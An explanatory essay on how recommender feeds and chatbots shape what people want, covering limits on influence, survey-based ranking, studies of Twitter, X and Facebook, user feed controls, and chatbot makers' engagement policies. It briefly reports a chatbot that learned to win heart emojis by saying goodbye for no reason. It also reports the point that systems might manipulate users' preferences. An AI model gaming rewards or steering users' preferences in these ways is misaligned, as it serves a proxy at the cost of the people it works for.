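Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both. But higher-level values can change too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements more lenient or stricter, and that the effect lasted at least two weeks. This is only indirect evidence about meta-preferences, because the experiment measured moral judgements. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could try to change what people want to want, then treat the result as their permission for everything that follows, but they leave open how easy that would be.

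Even a stable and sincere meta-preference doesn't always deserve priority. Ruth may vaguely wish she were the kind of person who keeps up with everyone, but love her evenings with the runners. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, but they give no method for weighing them. They also point out that asking what Ruth would want after calm reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes she trusts her calm judgement more than her feelings. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge at emotional moments.

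Learning meta-preferences would add information that the ratings lack. This would probably settle Bob's case, but somebody would still have to decide which of Ruth's wishes comes first.

### Limits on how much a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that systems like these will inevitably change what people want, so designers should limit and guide that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their model also separates a person's beliefs from their preferences, and the app's layout from the choices the software makes within it.

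The system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints. It should:

- avoid setting a person's layers of preference against one another;
- produce results that the person still endorses at the end;
- limit how far it moves the person from a baseline;
- avoid making the person's factual beliefs less accurate;
- keep more of the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

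The constraint on beliefs helps distinguish the cases that the ratings couldn't. If the conspiracy theories are false, a system that converts Bob to them violates the constraint, while introducing Colin to the running club misleads nobody. The constraint might also help Ruth. If the feed stopped showing her Petra's posts and she concluded that Petra had lost interest in her, the system could correct that belief without telling her which friend to prefer. But the constraint covers only factual mistakes, so it wouldn't stop a feed from gradually teaching Ruth to value quick replies over loyalty.

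The constraint on endorsement is weaker protection, since it relies on the person's final state of mind. A converted Bob would pass it easily.

For the limit on influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under the baseline:

gap at step t = distance between the two sets of expected preferences

sum of all gaps ≤ B

each gap ≤ δmax

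They describe B as a budget for total influence and δmax as a limit on its speed, but the formulas don't quite match that description. Suppose Ruth's interest in running would stay at a baseline of 2 out of 10 without the app, and the app raises it by one point a month. Over the first four months, the gap between her interest and the baseline is 1, 2, 3 and then 4. If δmax is 3, the fourth month breaks the limit, even though her interest rose slowly. A jump from 2 to 5 in a single month would be allowed. The δmax condition therefore limits how far Ruth's interest can be from the baseline. To limit speed, it would have to compare each month's gap with the one before.

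The budget has a similar problem. If Ruth's interest jumps to 5 and stays there, the change uses 3 points of the budget every month. With a budget of 10, the app would exceed it in the fourth month, even if it had done nothing to influence her since the first. Given enough time, any lasting change would exceed any budget, even a change she is glad of.

Averages can also hide influence. If an app were equally likely to make Ruth love running or hate it, her expected interest might stay the same, which would make the gap zero.

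Designers could repair these formulas, but the larger difficulty is that Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how high to set each limit. They acknowledge this, and think much of the framework's value lies in making these choices explicit. They also call their five constraints "meta-preferences", a term Franklin and his co-authors used for the wishes of the person being influenced. In Kanwal and Tran's framework, the designers choose the constraints, and Ruth may not agree with their choices.

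### Who sets the baseline and the limits

A feed has no obvious way to do nothing, so somebody has to choose the baseline. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing honest news as inaction because a site that ranked posts by users' votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait as the baseline, a system that showed honest news would have counted as the one influencing people.

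Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting. No intervention may be a fair baseline for a feed, while a human tutor may be a better one for educational software. They add that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone then has to decide which preferences are harmful enough to justify intervening, and limits on influence were meant to avoid that judgement.

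A company that made these choices alone could make almost any system pass. Suppose it promises to change users' interests by no more than one point a year and uses the previous year's feed as the baseline. Ruth's interests could shift by five points in five years without the company breaking its promise. Publishing the baseline and keeping it fixed would make such a shift easier to detect.

Letting users set their own limits would respect the differences between them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Others, such as Colin, may want a push. But few people could say how many points of influence they would accept, so they would need choices they can understand, such as whether the app may introduce them to new hobbies or hide friends they haven't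 answered.

Researchers have begun to write rules of this kind for chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging whether a conversation has distorted someone's values. Helping a person express values they already held doesn't count as distortion, nor does correcting a factual mistake that had shaped their view. By these criteria, telling Ruth that Petra still posts about her would be acceptable. The criteria are clear enough to apply, but they too depend on the researchers' judgement about which changes are legitimate.

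Individual limits also leave out people like Petra, who can't change Ruth's settings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how the effects of alignment across whole populations depend on people's social connections and on how much people differ. Serving a group's combined preferences can go wrong in the same way as serving Bob's. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system built to satisfy a group over time might start with actions that nobody in the group wants, if those actions would later make everyone agree.

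## Ranking by what users say they want

Most people would find it easier to say whether they want to see a particular post than to set a limit on a feed's influence. A platform could collect these answers and rank posts by them instead of by predicted clicks and replies.

Many companies already rank content to some extent by what users say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* cites a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms train models to predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", and that using these predictions in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service.

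Platforms still give engagement much more weight than survey answers, partly because they record far more clicks. A model that predicts survey answers may also have to rely on clicks, as Facebook's notification software does.

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. But people scroll quickly and may choose differently when they stop to think, which is the argument for asking them what they want.

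### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

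For each tweet, survey participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions the author expressed and what emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranked tweets scored higher.

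| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

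Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, which suggests that they prefer it. When asked, however, people showed only a slight preference for it, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers had assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back, so they expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry. People did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

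The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated about twenty tweets one by one, whereas people usually scroll past much of what they see. GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets' emotions and hostility much as the participants did, so those results probably don't depend on participants misreading their opponents.

### A feed ranked by the answers

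Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to see more. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, and the researchers broke ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

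Ruth may have good reason not to want insults in her feed, but ranking by what she says she wants might also show her fewer reasonable posts from people who disagree with her. The experiment can't show how large this effect would be on a real platform. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the tweets in the pool, so the pool may have contained few polite posts from the other side.

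The researchers avoided much of the problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The feed became much less hostile and did not show people more from their own side. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers, so this rule can have a large effect. But the designers' view of hostility then helps decide what people see, along with the users' wishes.

Asking users what they want can remove biases they don't endorse, but it may strengthen the ones they do. Correcting Facebook's ranking with users' ratings would reduce the racial bias that Agan and colleagues found, because the ratings didn't share it. On politics, however, users' answers favoured their own side.

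The researchers only rearranged tweets that people had already rated, so nobody used the new feed. The result doesn't show how long people would have spent on it or whether they would have come back.

### Values and angry replies

People can also describe their general values instead of rating individual posts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with the posts in their feeds. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, such as caring, tradition or concern for nature.

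The researchers measured the match on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. But of these posts, X's software tended to promote those expressing values that mattered less to the user, with an average match of −0.15. The average was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

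Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but for replies the match was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the data, but Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ruth replies to a post because it infuriates her, weights like these strongly favor showing her more posts like it.

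Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could become a loop in which angry replies bring more infuriating posts. They did not test the loop experimentally, and their data on what individuals engaged with came from only 149 people. If they are right, a platform could serve people's values better without asking them anything, by giving less weight to replies and more to likes and reposts.

### What people say their ties are worth

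Post ratings don't measure how much a user values the person who wrote the post. Aral, Benzell and colleagues asked about people directly in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025, revised 2026). They surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X in two waves.

Participants stated the smallest payment they would accept to give up a platform for a month. The researchers told them that a random few would receive real offers based on their answers, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, participants wanted $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X.

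The 10,528 people in the first wave also named their four closest connections on a platform and any four others, then ranked all eight by value. Combining these surveys with data on how many connections people had, the researchers estimate that direct connections account for a share of a platform's value ranging from 8.1% on X to 23.7% on Facebook. On Facebook, this averages about $24 a month per user. If Ruth valued her 240 Facebook friends at that average, it would come to about ten cents a month per friend.

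Users valued connections to family more than connections to people they knew only online, and they placed a much lower value on connections to people they never met in person. Living with someone raised the value of a Facebook connection the most, by 4.6 cents a month.

The paper is inconsistent about weak ties. According to its abstract, weaker ties are more valuable on LinkedIn and X, but its results section reports that people valued closer ties more on every platform. The "weaker ties" in the abstract may partly be work contacts, which people valued most on LinkedIn and least on Facebook.

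The high value participants placed on housemates is odd if their answers measure what a platform adds, because people can talk to a housemate without Facebook. Participants may instead have ranked people by how much they cared about them. That could also explain why they valued someone more if they were connected to that person on another platform too. Aral and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that platforms complement each other, but people may add those they care about on every platform they use. The researchers did not vary anyone's connections, and they acknowledge that other factors could have affected their estimates.

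A company that used such rankings to order its feed would probably favour close friends. That might suit Ruth on Facebook, where Petra's posts would move up. On LinkedIn it could work against her, because in the experiments there moderately weak ties were the most likely to lead to a job, and she can't know in advance which acquaintance will hear of a vacancy.

What people say they value can also reflect prejudice. On Facebook, though not on the other platforms, white participants valued connections to other white people more than connections to people of other races. Asking people to rank their friends may therefore introduce a bias that asking about posts, as Agan and colleagues did, would avoid.

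### Four weeks without Facebook

The price someone names while using a platform every day may change if they stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

People who deactivated Facebook spent less time online and more time socialising with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved, while their knowledge of the news declined. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and valued it less.

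The lower value could mean that people had discovered they needed Facebook less than they thought, lost a habit, or found other ways to hear from friends. In each case, what people say a platform is worth depends partly on whether they have been using it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much people benefit. The prices in the later surveys may overstate it too, since they came from active users.

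The experiment does not establish that Facebook had kept people from their friends in general. Most of the participants' friends were still on Facebook and could tell them about parties and birthdays. If everyone had left at once, some of that socialising might have been harder to arrange.

### Controls that users can write themselves

Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want in their own words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, a feature that uses AI to summarise the topics that shape a user's recommendations and lets users type in topics they want to see more or less of. The feature started with Reels in the United States and had reached the main feed worldwide, in English, by June 2026. Posts chosen because of one of these topics carry a label such as "From Running".

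Ruth could therefore use the feature to ask for more about running, but not for more from Petra. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that the feature doesn't let people request more posts from accounts they follow. It doesn't cover many of Ruth's wishes, which are about people rather than subjects.

On Threads, Meta's competitor to X, users can say what they want in their feed by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo." Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants fewer posts about a television show they haven't caught up on. The request affects the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to MediaPost's *Threads Users Can Now Personalize Their Feed With AI Prompts*. Because the requests are public, few people would want to use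 them for something private, such as asking for fewer wedding photos after a divorce.

Other controls let users choose whose posts they see. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook feed that shows only friends' updates, and custom feeds on Threads that can show posts from specific people. These feeds would help Ruth if she remembered to open them.

There is little evidence on how many people use such controls, and Instagram's announcement gives no figures. A columnist at Social Media Today doubts that many of Instagram's three billion users will edit their preferences, and suspects that Meta offers the option mainly to quiet complaints. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes that would open the feature with a swipe, which suggests that it was too hard to find.

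There is also little evidence about what the controls achieve. Milli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users often struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even with controls. An experiment could offer the new written controls to a random half of users, then ask everyone a month later how well their feeds suited them.

Many users say they want a simpler feed that shows posts from the people they follow in chronological order. Mosseri replies that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this while Australia was consulting on whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed, so he had a reason to stress its faults. Still, the claim about satisfaction is plausible, because someone who has followed hundreds of accounts while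 software hid most of their posts may not enjoy seeing them all. People might like a chronological feed more if they had chosen whom to follow knowing they would see every post.

### What AI developers say about engagement

Companies that make chatbots also have to choose between what keeps people coming back and what those people would want on reflection. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. It says Claude should not try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone just wants working code and doesn't need a programming lesson.

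OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has included a section on real-world relationships since October 2025. Under it, models should support users' connections with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to care whether people who come to it for emotional support also have support elsewhere. The main difference is that Anthropic gives more weight to what the person would endorse, which is harder to check than whether a chatbot discouraged someone from calling a friend.

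Both documents describe intentions, but neither measures how the models affect people's friendships. Training can also make a model behave in ways its makers didn't intend, as when Meta's chatbot learned to get more heart emojis by saying goodbye for no reason. To measure the effect on friendships, a company would have to follow users for months and ask them, and ideally their friends, how often they were in touch.

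Learning each user's preferences separately could make a chatbot both more helpful and more influential. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on everyone's average preferences produces a model that suits nobody very well. She lists manipulation and value lock-in among the risks of personalization, but thinks safety limits shared by all users can keep these risks manageable.

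### Whether the answers are the users' own

Asking people what they want is less useful if the system has already shaped their answers, as two years with the feed may have shaped Ruth's. The feed has also influenced what she gets to rate. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so even their chronological comparison feed partly reflects earlier rankings. The experiment on X later found evidence of this.

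Feeds can't have completely shaped what people say they want, because people's answers still differ from what feeds show them. Twitter users liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones, and X promoted posts that tended to conflict with users' stated values. These studies can't show how much feeds have shaped those answers, because a feed could have moved someone's wishes halfway towards what it shows and still left a gap.

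The gap would be harder to interpret on a platform that ranked by people's answers. Twitter's software had no incentive to change what participants told Milli and her colleagues. A system whose success depends on users' answers does have an incentive to influence those answers, so the gap could narrow because the posts got better or because users became easier to please.

A platform could partly check whether its feed has shaped what users say they want by asking a random group of volunteers to stop using it for four weeks, then asking them and a comparison group whom they would like to hear from. Different answers would mean that recent use had affected them. Even if the answers were the same, the feed might still have shaped both groups' wishes years earlier, since a month away doesn't undo old friendships or restore lost ones.

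The volunteers should write down names without looking at the app. A survey about posts can't show that Ruth misses Petra, who hardly ever posts, but Ruth might put Petra's name first on a blank page. Better ranking would do little for Ruth, because Petra has almost no posts to rank. The app could ask Ruth whether she wants a reminder to call Petra.
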